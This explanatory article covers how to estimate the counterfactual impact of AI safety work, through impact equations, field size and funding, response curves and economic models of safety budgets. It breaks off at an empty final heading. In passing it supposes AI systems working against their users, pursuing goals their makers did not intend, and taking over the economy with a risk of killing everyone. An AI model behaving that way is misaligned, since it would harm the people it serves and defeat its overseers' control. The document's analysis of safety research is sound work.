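# Estimating the counterfactual impact of AI safety work

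## What a counterfactual estimate measures

AI safety is work to reduce the risk that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, which here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who could do or fund this work have other uses for their time and money. For example, a computer science graduate might have offers from a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and a company that makes hospital software. A donor with $100,000 could pay for roughly a year of one person's safety research or give the money to a malaria charity. Both want to know how much difference the safety option would make. An estimate of counterfactual impact is an attempt to quantify that difference.

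*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with a contribution and what would have happened without it. Suppose a graduate has two job offers, one from a group that looks for flaws in AI models and one to work on hospital software. She would find ten serious flaws in her first year with the group. If she declines, the group will hire its second choice, who would find eight. Her counterfactual impact on the group's work is therefore two flaws, even though she would find ten herself. To choose between the offers, she has to do the same subtraction for the hospital job.

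Average and marginal impact are also easy to confuse, but they differ in practice. If 1,000 researchers have together lowered the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, their *average impact* is a thousandth of a percentage point each. The *marginal impact* is whatever one more researcher would add. That could be much less than the average, for instance because the first thousand took the most promising problems. The graduate and the donor are both deciding about the next unit of work, so they need the marginal figure, though usually they can find only the average.

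Most safety projects will probably not change the final outcome, and a few might change it a good deal. An *expected value* accounts for this by weighting each possible result by its probability and adding them up. A project with a 1 in 100 chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, and no effect otherwise, has an expected effect of 0.01 percentage points. This is one *basis point*, the difference between a 10% probability of catastrophe and 9.99%. Basis points measure the absolute change in risk, so an estimate in basis points depends on how large the risk was to begin with. If two people agree that a project removes a hundredth of the risk, but one puts the risk at 10% and the other at 1%, their estimates of its impact will be ten basis points and one basis point.

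### The impact equation

Most estimates in this area are versions of one multiplication:

> impact = probability of catastrophe × fraction removed by one more unit of work × contributor's productivity relative to the average × share that would not have happened anyway

The first factor is the chance of the catastrophe if nobody adds to the existing effort. The second is the share of that chance that one more unit of average work (a researcher-year or a sum of money) would remove. On most accounts, this share shrinks as the field grows. The third is how much this person or project achieves relative to the average. The fourth removes whatever someone else would have done anyway.

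In an example with invented numbers, the probability of catastrophe is 10%, and one more researcher-year removes one part in 100,000 of it. The graduate is twice as productive as the average researcher, and half of what she does would have happened without her. Multiplying these four factors gives a risk reduction of one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point, for a year of her work. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 lives saved. If the donor's $100,000 pays for exactly this year of work, and nobody else would have paid for it, the gift buys risk reduction at $10 million per basis point. Donors often compare such projects in dollars per basis point. Errors in the factors also multiply, so if each of the four is double its true value, the answer is sixteen times too high.

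The fourth factor is the easiest to forget. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, uses the example of BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. Nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now have full-time jobs in AI safety, but many of them would have joined the field anyway. If the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot can claim credit for around 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the estimate is proportional to it, so 3% would give 30 careers and 30% would give 300.

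An older formula has much the same form. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt estimated the value of spending one more dollar on a research problem of unknown difficulty as *kB*/*z*. *B* is the benefit of having the solution this year rather than next, *z* is total spending on the problem so far, and *k* is a constant for how tractable the problem is. One more dollar raises the chance of success by *k*/*z*, so it adds less when more has already been spent. With a benefit of $3 billion, past spending of $100 million and *k* at 1/15, the next dollar is worth $2. *B* corresponds roughly to the probability of catastrophe in the equation above, and *k*/*z* to the fraction removed.

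His *B* also exposes a weakness in the fourth factor. Cotton-Barratt points out that if one group doesn't work on a problem, the solution usually comes later, and only sometimes never comes. If somebody else would have made a finding two years later, the first group's work was only partly replaceable, and a single "share" has to represent the value of having the finding two years earlier.

The second factor may be negative. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), commissioned by the charity evaluator SoGive, acknowledges that the AI safety community may have done net harm by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become. It notes that the rationality community, an intellectual movement close to the early AI safety field, played a part in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper's model counts only benefits, on the ground that technical safety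 research is relatively harmless. A reader who thinks the research does net harm would make the second factor negative, in which case a more productive contributor does more damage.

### The field in 2026

Anyone who estimates counterfactual impact from the total effect of safety work has to divide that total by the size of the field.

Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, try to work out what a model is computing by examining its internals (*interpretability*), or design safeguards that would hold even if a model were working against its users (*control*). Policy and governance work is more varied. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of what the field has published about its hiring needs, lists legal and policy research, lobbying, compliance work and the drafting of internal rules at AI companies. Field-builders recruit and train people through courses,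 university groups, shared offices and fellowships, in which a newcomer typically spends some months on a project under a mentor. Operations staff support all of this work by running contracts, hiring and payroll.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own AI safety teams. Other employers include government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, independent non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, and university groups.

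Estimates of how many people work on AI safety vary by source. 80,000 Hours puts the full-time workforce at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. The later figure is based on a September 2025 tally of staff by organisation, which lists about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in all other work (two half-time people make one full-time equivalent). The entries are outside estimates, mostly based on websites, such as 50 technical staff at the AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. Some are too low and others too high. A researcher at one university centre, listed at 10, counted 18 technical people there. A member of an institute listed at 25 thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The larger problem is that the tally covers organisations known for AI safety, so it misses academics who do the same research under another name.

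Looser estimates are higher. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from February 2026, says "only a few thousand people" work on the most important challenges from AI, a broader category. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, is confident that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, work on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) alone, and says that newer estimates commissioned by the charity have not been published. So 1,100 is best read as a low count for autumn 2025, with two or three thousand plausible a year later. Using 3,000 people instead of 1,100 cuts the average share of any given total per person to a little over a third of what it was.

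Technical headcount is also changing quickly. It had been growing at about 21% a year, which would have taken it from 600 people to about 725 by September 2026. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that research fellowships alone will produce 2,000 to 2,500 people during 2026, about twice the 2025 total, and the field is short of senior people to supervise them. An estimate of the marginal impact of one more junior researcher in 2026 therefore applies to a very different field from the one in which the average impact was achieved.

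Funding for AI safety work has grown faster than the number of people doing it. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by an online grants platform, forecasts 2026 funding of $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $64 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Taallinn. Its table adds up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient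 Giving. Many entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder's grant can become part of another's budget. The table omits what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and most government funding.

A cost per researcher has to come from actual salaries and budgets, not from dividing total grants by total headcount. That division gives about half a million dollars per worker in 2025, several times the $70,000 to $150,000 a year that NunoSempere allows for a researcher. The two totals don't match because grants also pay for computing power and events, and funders count several years of funding at once. For example, Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant to BlueDot, $25.6 million according to Manifund, runs for three years. The headcount also includes company and government employees whom no philanthropist pays.

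### Why nobody can measure the final outcome

Medical researchers test a drug by giving it to randomly chosen patients and comparing them with the rest. NunoSempere calls randomised trials on existential risk impossible because nobody can start up several copies of the world and try a different safety strategy in each. Waiting doesn't help either, because a century without an AI catastrophe is what one would expect whether the probability of catastrophe was 10% or 9.99%.

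Even having spare worlds to experiment on would not help much, because the effects are so small. An experimenter would need about 140 million worlds in each arm to tell a 10% risk from a 9.99% risk by the usual standards of a clinical trial (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). That difference is one basis point, a hundred times the graduate's effect in the invented example.

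There is at least some evidence about two of the four factors, relative productivity and what would have happened anyway, because an employer can say how good the second-choice candidate was and a fellowship can ask its alumni what they would have done otherwise. Nobody observes the other two, the probability of catastrophe and the fraction of it that a year of work removes. Trials are also possible for earlier steps in the chain. A fellowship could admit some borderline applicants by lottery and pool several cohorts to get a decent sample. Without a lottery, it could compare applicants just above its bar for acceptance with those just below. NunoSempere suggests both, and remarks that few organisations working on existential risk have randomised anything. He is more pessimistic about laws, because although one can imagine comparing lobbying campaigns across times and places, there are too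 few of them.

The most ambitious substitute is a *model*. In a bottom-up model, the estimator assigns a probability to each step between a project and a safer world, then multiplies them. A top-down model starts with the whole field. NunoSempere prefers the top-down approach because a single researcher's chance of averting catastrophe is too small to judge intuitively. He guesses that the safety community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and spreads this over 300 to 10,000 people and their three to seven years of work so far. The highest cost per basis point in his resulting range is about 700 times the lowest. The estimate is also an average for the field, but he wants to use it to judge the next grant. To justify this, he argues that MATS, a selective research fellowship, probably does at least as well as the average because it picks and mentors its people carefully.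 That is plausible, but the argument covers only one programme, and diminishing returns tend to make the next grant less effective than the average.

*Intermediate outputs* are easier to measure. An evaluator counts research papers, meetings with policymakers or hours of mentoring, adjusts for quality, and assumes that twice the output means roughly twice the impact. This is adequate for comparing two organisations that produce the same thing. Comparing a research group with a lobbying group requires deciding how many papers are worth one meeting, which again depends on a judgement about how much each reduces the risk of catastrophe.

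*Comparisons* estimate a project's value relative to other projects instead of in absolute terms. One can ask several well-informed people how many times more valuable one project is than another and build a scale from their answers, or check whether a project is plainly worse than something else the same money could buy. That is often enough for a funding decision. Relying on another funder's choices for the comparison is riskier. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, spent around an hour on each grant, according to NunoSempere, and funders who all defer to one another can each pass over a project because they assume the others know something against it, when none of them does.

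Most grant evaluators actually rely on expert judgement and keep their bar for funding in their heads. Scoring sheets look more rigorous, but a project that scores twice as high on a checklist need not be twice as valuable, and may be less valuable if the checklist gives too little weight to what matters most. NunoSempere prefers that people write down their own numbers and reasons, read everyone else's, and then revise. This procedure shows where the experts disagree and lets them catch each other's mistakes, but they are all still guessing what fraction of the risk a year of work removes.

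## How risk falls as safety work grows

How much another year of research lowers the risk depends on how much research people have already done. The *response curve* is the probability of catastrophe as a function of *safety effort*, the total work done to reduce AI risk. Its slope at the current level of effort is the marginal effect of one more year. Nobody has observed this curve, so estimators argue for a shape on general grounds and then choose a number to go with it. They usually choose a roughly logarithmic shape, in which each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the one before. Much of the case for this shape comes from the essays Cotton-Barratt collected in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014), which are about research in general and use fusion power and medicine as their main examples.

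### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt begins with a single problem of difficulty *D*. Effort below *D* achieves nothing, and effort of *D* or more solves the problem. If people knew *D*, the response curve would be a single step. With a problem like fusion power, they don't know *D* even to the nearest factor of ten, so they have to spread their belief over many possible steps. The average of those steps is a smooth curve.

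He spreads the belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that *D* is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 100,000. Let *a* be the smallest effort that could plausibly be enough and *b* the largest that could be necessary. On the logarithmic scale the whole range has length ln(*b*/*a*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Effort of *z* covers ln(*z*/*a*) of that length, so:

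> chance of a solution by effort z = ln(z/a) / ln(b/a)

Doubling *z* always adds ln 2 to the top of this fraction, wherever in the range *z* lies. Differentiating gives the effect of one more unit of effort:

> extra chance from one more unit = 1 / (z · ln(b/a))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that making advanced AI safe takes between 1,000 (*a*) and 1,000,000 (*b*) researcher-years. Then ln(*b*/*a*) is 6.9, and each doubling of the work done adds 0.69/6.9, or 10 percentage points, to the chance of a solution. After 15,000 researcher-years the chance is 39%, and one more year adds 1/(15,000 × 6.9), or about 0.1 basis points. After 30,000 the chance is 49%, and one more year adds half as much. The reduction in risk is this added chance multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if the problem stays unsolved. If that probability is 20%, one more year of work after the first 15,000 reduces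 risk by 0.02 basis points.

Cotton-Barratt spreads the belief evenly as an approximation for people who are unsure even of the order of magnitude of *D*. His rough test is that they give no more than 30% probability to *D* lying between any *X* and 10*X*. (The illustration just fails this test, since it gives each factor of ten a third.) Someone that uncertain will have a wide, smooth distribution, which is never very far from flat. In the example he draws, the flat version is off by not much more than a factor of two over the central range.

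The figure of 0.1 basis points also leaves out what researchers have learned from 15,000 years of trying. If they would have recognised a solution and haven't found one, then every difficulty below 15,000 years is ruled out, and the probability is spread over the higher difficulties. The next year then adds 1/(*z* · ln(*b*/*z*)), or 0.16 basis points. It is unclear how much of this update to make in AI safety, because a technique that works on today's models may or may not work on far more capable ones. Researchers could therefore already have a solution without knowing it, or think they have one when they don't.

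Someone who can't name an upper limit on the effort needed would use a *Pareto* distribution, which has a long tail and no largest value. After *z* units of effort without success, the next unit has an α/*z* chance of succeeding, where α describes how thick the tail is. Cotton-Barratt finds α harder to judge than an upper limit. With either distribution, the marginal effect falls roughly in proportion to 1/*z*.

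### A field of many problems

For a single problem, a logarithmic curve describes only the results people should expect beforehand. The actual result is still a step from unsolved to solved. For a field made up of many problems, Cotton-Barratt argues separately that the actual results should also follow a logarithmic curve.

Suppose that a field has ten problems that take about one year each, ten that take about 10 years and ten that take about 100, and that all thirty solutions are equally useful. Researchers who start with the easiest spend 10 years on the first ten problems, 100 on the next ten and 1,000 on the last ten. Each tenfold increase in work adds about the same benefit. This holds only if difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and if benefits are broadly similar in size and have little to do with difficulty. The earlier single-problem model is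 more suitable for anyone who thinks that AI safety depends on one breakthrough.

Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt looks at two extremes. In the first, researchers know everything and take the problems in order of benefit per unit of effort, which again gives roughly logarithmic returns in the middle of the range. In the second, they know nothing and work on all the problems at once, and returns diminish more slowly. One of his spreadsheets has 100 equally useful problems, each 5% harder than the last. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort cuts the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, where a logarithmic curve would halve it. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9. He is inclined to discount the difference from the logarithmic curve, because it arises from having fewer problems left to work on, and real fields usually open up new questions as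 they grow.

Most of Cotton-Barratt's data come from cases where output grew linearly while resources grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. He cites Nicholas Rescher's 1978 book *Scientific Progress*, which reported this pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also risen about linearly while spending has grown exponentially. Two of his examples are further from research. Manufacturing costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles, and people's quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of what they consume.

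This is weak evidence for any particular field. We would also see a straight line if research stayed equally productive while something else got harder, such as winning approval for a drug, and Cotton-Barratt concedes that the drug figures may have more than one cause. He also found Rescher's work by searching for the pattern his theory predicted, so his search was likely to turn up cases that fit.

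Roland Wagner-Döbler, one of Cotton-Barratt's sources, compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number, and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in young ones. A field would have square-root returns if, for example, there were ten times as many problems at each tenfold step up in difficulty. Doubling the effort would then raise total output by 41%, and the marginal return would fall by 29%, instead of the 50% expected under logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure that counting leading contributors is a good way to measure progress. But AI safety had a few dozen full-time workers in 2017, so there seems to be little reason to use the curve for mature fields as the default.

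### How much tractability can differ

In this literature, *tractability* is the fraction of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it. If returns are logarithmic, this fraction probably differs by at most a factor of about 100 between any two problems that people seriously consider working on.

According to a 2022 argument, nearly all problems have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved per doubling of resources. The argument starts from a middling problem, with a 10% chance per doubling. A problem ten times as tractable would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and people rarely leave important problems that easy unsolved. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10% chance. With that many resources, people could probably do better than 10% on most problems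 that can be solved at all.

Cotton-Barratt had reached a similar conclusion from the threshold model, in which tractability is roughly *p*/ln(*y*/*z*), where *z* is the effort so far and *p* is the chance of success by the time total effort reaches *y*. If one person thinks an even chance of success takes 100 times the effort so far, and another thinks it takes a million times, their estimates of the difficulty differ by a factor of 10,000. The logarithms are 4.6 and 13.8, so their estimates of tractability differ by only a factor of three.

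The argument assumes that the problem has a solution, that somebody has an idea of how to begin, and that returns are logarithmic. Physicists don't work on teleportation because they have no line of attack, and doubling their number wouldn't give them one. Returns aren't logarithmic for jobs like clearing a heap of rubbish, where twice the money removes twice as much. Critics of AI safety research often deny that the problem can be solved or that current approaches are a start on it. Even someone who accepts all the assumptions is left with a range of 1% to 100%, which carries over directly into any estimate of impact.

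### A fixed fraction per doubling

Most estimates for AI safety skip the threshold and apply a rule to the risk itself. Each time cumulative safety effort doubles, the probability of catastrophe falls by a fraction *r*, the *risk reduction per doubling*. If the probability is *P*₀ at effort *z*₀, then at effort *z* it is:

> P(z) = P₀ · (1 − r)^log₂(z/z₀)

This is the same as *P*₀ · (*z*/*z*₀)^(−*c*), with *c* = −log₂(1 − *r*). Differentiating gives the amount by which one more unit of effort lowers the risk:

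> fall in risk from one more unit = c · P(z) / z

For small values of *r*, *c* is about 1.44 times *r*. A 5% reduction per doubling gives a *c* of 0.074, and a 10% reduction gives 0.152. With a 10% probability of catastrophe and 15,000 researcher-years of effort, one more researcher-year therefore lowers the risk by 0.005 or 0.01 basis points, respectively. The higher figure is 1/100,000 of the total risk, the same fraction assumed for the graduate in the earlier invented example.

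The rule follows from the Pareto version of the threshold model, in which the chance that the problem is still unsolved falls by the same fraction with every doubling. It also matches Cotton-Barratt's explanation for falling manufacturing costs. He assumes that the effects of separate improvements multiply, so two discoveries that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. If the number of discoveries grows logarithmically, costs fall by a fixed percentage per doubling. The effects of separate safeguards might multiply in the same way, though not if the safeguards share a weakness. Neither argument gives a value for *r*.

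The usual values for the effect of a doubling are 5% to 10%. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, describes a career calculator that uses 5% by default and traces the range to a comment on a 2022 forum post. The post had taken a 10% chance that researchers would avert a disaster and divided it by the number of researchers. The commenter pointed out that this gives the average effect, not the marginal one, and thought it better to spread the chance over successive doublings. The commenter added that the results would be a bit smaller than the post's if a doubling were worth 5–10%, but gave no data or argument for that range. Hazem acknowledges that nobody has measured the figure and that, for now, it has to be made up.

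A number with that history could still be about right. One way to check is to work out what someone would have to believe to arrive at it. In the threshold illustration, the chance that the problem remains unsolved is 61% after 15,000 researcher-years and 51% after one more doubling. That is a relative fall of 16.5%, well above the usual range. To get 5% for the next doubling from the threshold model alone, someone would have to spread the difficulty evenly over another twenty doublings, up to a million times the effort so far. It is more natural to accept the illustration but give only a 30% chance that the outcome depends on research at all, which also gives about 5%.

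People can also estimate *r* from an intuition about how much a large increase in effort would reduce the risk. If a thousandfold increase would remove a fifth of the risk, *r* is about 2%. If a tenfold increase would halve the risk, *r* is 19%. Both views are reasonable, but the second makes another year of work about ten times as valuable as the first does.

A rougher check against the past requires an estimate of the total effort so far. Cotton-Barratt gives this total as *R*/(1 − 1/(1 + *f*)), where *R* is the effort the field now uses each year and *f* is its annual growth rate, assumed constant. With 1,100 people and growth of 21% a year, the total is about 6,300 researcher-years, counting all staff as researchers. But the field grew faster in its early years, and growth from 50 people to 1,100 over eight years would imply a total nearer 3,400.

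The higher total is six doublings from 100 researcher-years, where we start the rule because it makes no sense at zero. The popular default of 5% per doubling therefore implies that the field has already removed 26% of the original risk. NunoSempere's guess for the reduction so far was 0.01% to 2%. If he means percentage points, and the risk began at 10%, his range corresponds to an *r* of between 0.02% and 4%, so the 5% default is more optimistic than even the top of his range. With *r* at 5%, the average researcher-year so far removed about five times as much risk as the next one will.

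If safety work has done net harm, *r* is negative. In a comment on the calculator, Michael Dickens argued that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialise, which sped up its development. Hazem gave the example of a 90% chance that each doubling lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which still averages to an 8% reduction. The average falls to zero only when the harm is as likely as the benefit or much larger than it.

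### Curves with other shapes

All of these curves make the first years of work the most valuable, which may be wrong. The curve could instead be S-shaped, so that the effect of each additional unit of work rises to a peak and then falls. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for vaccinating billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference.

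A field might also need a minimum size. Cotton-Barratt describes a problem with one part of unknown difficulty and another that takes a known amount of work. Until people have done the second part, they have no chance of success. In AI safety, that part could be the engineering needed to put any solution into practice.

The table compares the S-curve and the minimum-size version with the earlier illustration. The S-curve here is *z*²/(*z*² + *m*²), where *m* is 31,600 researcher-years, the midpoint of the same range on a logarithmic scale. The minimum-size version adds 10,000 years of predictable work to the original problem. Each entry shows how much one more researcher-year raises the chance of a solution, in basis points.

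| Effort so far (researcher-years) | Logarithmic | S-curve | Minimum of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 15,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.016 |

At 3,000 years, the logarithmic curve gives eight times the value of the S-curve, and the minimum-size version gives none. By 15,000, the order has reversed, and at 100,000 the choice of curve hardly matters. AI safety is probably somewhere between the first two rows, where estimates depend most on which curve is assumed. On the S-curve, returns are still increasing at 3,000, so a recruit who joins then also makes the next recruit slightly more valuable.

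The zero in the table applies if effort stops soon after 3,000 years of work. If other people will bring the total to 15,000 anyway, a year of work done early adds one year to the final total, so it has the value shown in the 15,000 row.

Safety research has to be ready before the AI systems that need it become dangerous, so the value of extra work depends on the total done by then. Suppose the field has done 6,300 researcher-years of work and the total grows by 21% a year. It will reach 13,600 in four years and 29,000 in eight. If each doubling of that total cuts the risk by 5%, one more researcher-year removes one part in 85,000 of the risk if the deadline is now, one part in 180,000 if it is in four years and one part in 390,000 if it is in eight. An estimator who expects eight more years but uses today's total gets an answer more than four times too high.

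All the formulas above count a year of work the same whenever it happens, so they leave out two effects of a near deadline. First, unfinished work has no value, so a three-year project with a 40% chance of missing the deadline loses 40% of its expected value. Second, some work can't be sped up by adding researchers, such as a solution that needs five successive steps of a year each when the deadline is three years away.

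Finally, the problem may have no solution. In a reply to readers of the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt took the value work would have if success were known to be possible and multiplied it by *p*, the probability that the problem is soluble. If *p* is 50%, the year at 15,000 in the original illustration adds 0.05 basis points instead of 0.1.

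He also recommends using one's present estimate of *p*, which a long run of failure should lower. If the problem is insoluble, 15,000 years were certain to pass without a solution. If it is soluble, the chance of this was 61%. Someone whose estimate began at 50% should therefore now be at 38%. But failure has also ruled out the lower levels of difficulty, and this has raised the value of the next year to 0.16 basis points if the problem is soluble. Multiplying that value by 38% gives 0.06 basis points, so in this case the two effects of failure nearly cancel.

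*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) gives another reason not to read too much into failure. In its economic model, a failed attempt may mean that the problem is hard or only that the idea was bad. A problem-solver who can't tell which of these is true does best by alternating between new ideas and ones abandoned earlier. Ten years of failure with a single approach to AI safety should therefore lower *p* by less than ten years of failure spread over many approaches.

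## Economic models of how much to spend and when

Setting a budget from a response curve also requires knowing what a reduction in risk is worth and what else the money could buy. A few economists have put all of this into one model, and some arrive at budgets of several percent of a country's income, far above the roughly $1.85 billion forecast for 2026.

### Jones's model of the budget

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, starts from the value that US government agencies put on a life when they write safety rules, which is around $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). His main case counts only people alive today. His benchmark is Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%,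 though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

In the model, people spend a share of their income on safety for *T* years and consume the rest. At the end of that period the catastrophe either happens or it doesn't. The risk depends on *X*, the total spent, measured in years of GDP:

> risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable part that one year of GDP would remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and *T* is ten years. Spending a year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The curve is almost straight at the start, unlike in the rules based on doublings, where the first dollars reduce risk the most.

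People should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three terms:

> share of income spent / share consumed = η × δ × V

The first term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second, δ, is the risk that remains. *V* is the value of the rest of a person's life in years of consumption, about 180 ($10 million divided by $56,000). If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the product of the three is 1.8%. For small changes, η equals the exponent *c* in the rule for doublings. If η is 0.01, each doubling reduces the risk by only 0.7%, well below the usual 5% to 10%.

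That calculation is rough. When he solves the full model, the best budget under his baseline assumptions is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The table shows how the best budget changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best budget (% of GDP per year) |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
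| A year of GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A year of GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 |
| Catastrophe would come in 5 years | 16.9 |
| Catastrophe would come in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

The best budget can be smaller when spending works better. If spending a year of GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best budget falls, because it takes less money to remove most of that risk.

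Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2%, the removable fraction from between 0% and 100%, and the other inputs from similarly wide ranges. The average best budget was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. The result depends mainly on the risk multiplied by the two measures of how well spending works. Dividing either measure by five, or the risk by ten, reduces the best budget to zero. Jones chose the ranges for both measures himself because there are no data on what spending a year of GDP would do.

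The March 2025 draft also seems to contain a units error. In the baseline, each person gives up 15.8% of income for ten years, about $134,000 in all, to reduce the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The spending looks worthwhile in the model only because the fall in risk is calculated from ten years of spending, while the cost is calculated from a single year of lost consumption.

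Apart from some discounting, counting the spending in all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The budget of 15.8% is then optimal for a risk of 10%. For a risk of 1%, the optimal budget is the one Jones gives for 0.1%, which is zero. So his conclusion holds for people who think the risk is around 10%, but not for the cautious estimate of 1% on which he bases much of his case.

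### How much risk a planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate the highest probability of extinction that a benevolent planner would accept for the sake of faster economic growth. In their model, the planner can allow AI to take over the running of the economy. Growth then speeds up enormously if the AI shares human goals, but everyone dies at once if it doesn't.

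The extinction risk a planner would accept for faster growth from AI depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a parameter θ. With a discount rate of 3% a year, and growth of 30% a year under AI compared with 1.75% without it, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction if θ is 1, 0.28% if θ is 1.5, and about 0.001% if θ is 2. The paper's text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, but its table lists 0.0028 as a fraction, which is 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which fit most estimates of how people behave. At those values, wellbeing has an upper limit however much people consume, so even explosive growth adds only a limited amount.

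How much it adds depends on how close people already are to the ceiling. The three limits above all imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which would mean people could survive on about a dollar a year. With θ at 1.5, people are then already within half a percent of the ceiling. If present consumption were 100 times subsistence, the same formula would give a limit of about 6%, more than twenty times higher. The planner would still be cautious, but the limits above are extremely small in large part because they start from such a high ratio of consumption to subsistence.

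Growiec and Prettner also ask what the planner would pay to reduce the probability of extinction to zero, and they conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. That price shows how much removing the whole risk is worth, but not how much of the risk a given sum would remove. Jones includes the effect of spending on risk in his model, but as an assumption, and neither paper measures it.

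### When to do the work

A budget also has to be spread over time. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that people should start with work that makes later work more effective, such as choosing a direction and helping the field grow, and leave most of the direct research until later. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) accepts much of this but adds a reason to do more direct research early, which is that nobody knows when the danger will arrive. If it arrives soon, only people working now will have had a chance to reduce it. There will be few of them, so with diminishing returns each year of their work counts for more than it would if the danger arrived later, after more people had worked on it.

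He splits the future into two scenarios. In the first, AI at roughly human level arrives within 20 years of 2015. In the second, it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. If returns are logarithmic, then:

> value of work on early AI / value of work on late AI = (p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁)

Here *p* is the probability of each scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the ratios. The median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes work on early AI 3.3 times as valuable as work on later AI. They thought the early scenario much less likely, but they also expected the later problem to get ten times as much work, which more than offsets this.

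His first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. His second assumes that the field grows exponentially from the work already done, so someone who adds 1% to the total today leaves it 1% larger at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so the late scenario loses its disadvantage. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has had so far. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much, which gives an early-to-late value ratio of 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable.

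Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models and leans weakly towards more work on early AI. The ratio in the first model ranges from 0.12, using the lowest answer to each question, to 153, using the highest. The probabilities have also changed since 2015. Growiec and Prettner cite a median forecast of 2032 from the prediction site Metaculus in April 2026, which is inside his early window. His second model also favours early work if the early scenario is more than a third as likely as the late one and the ratio of past work is still three.

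Both models treat the rest of the field as following a fixed rule, but other funders are also deciding when to give. If a large foundation is going to pay for early research anyway, a small donor may do more good by saving money for later. If the foundation would spend less because the donor has already given, an early gift adds less than it appears to (displaced funding). The best schedule for the field as a whole can therefore differ from the best schedule for an individual donor.

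### Dividing a laboratory's compute

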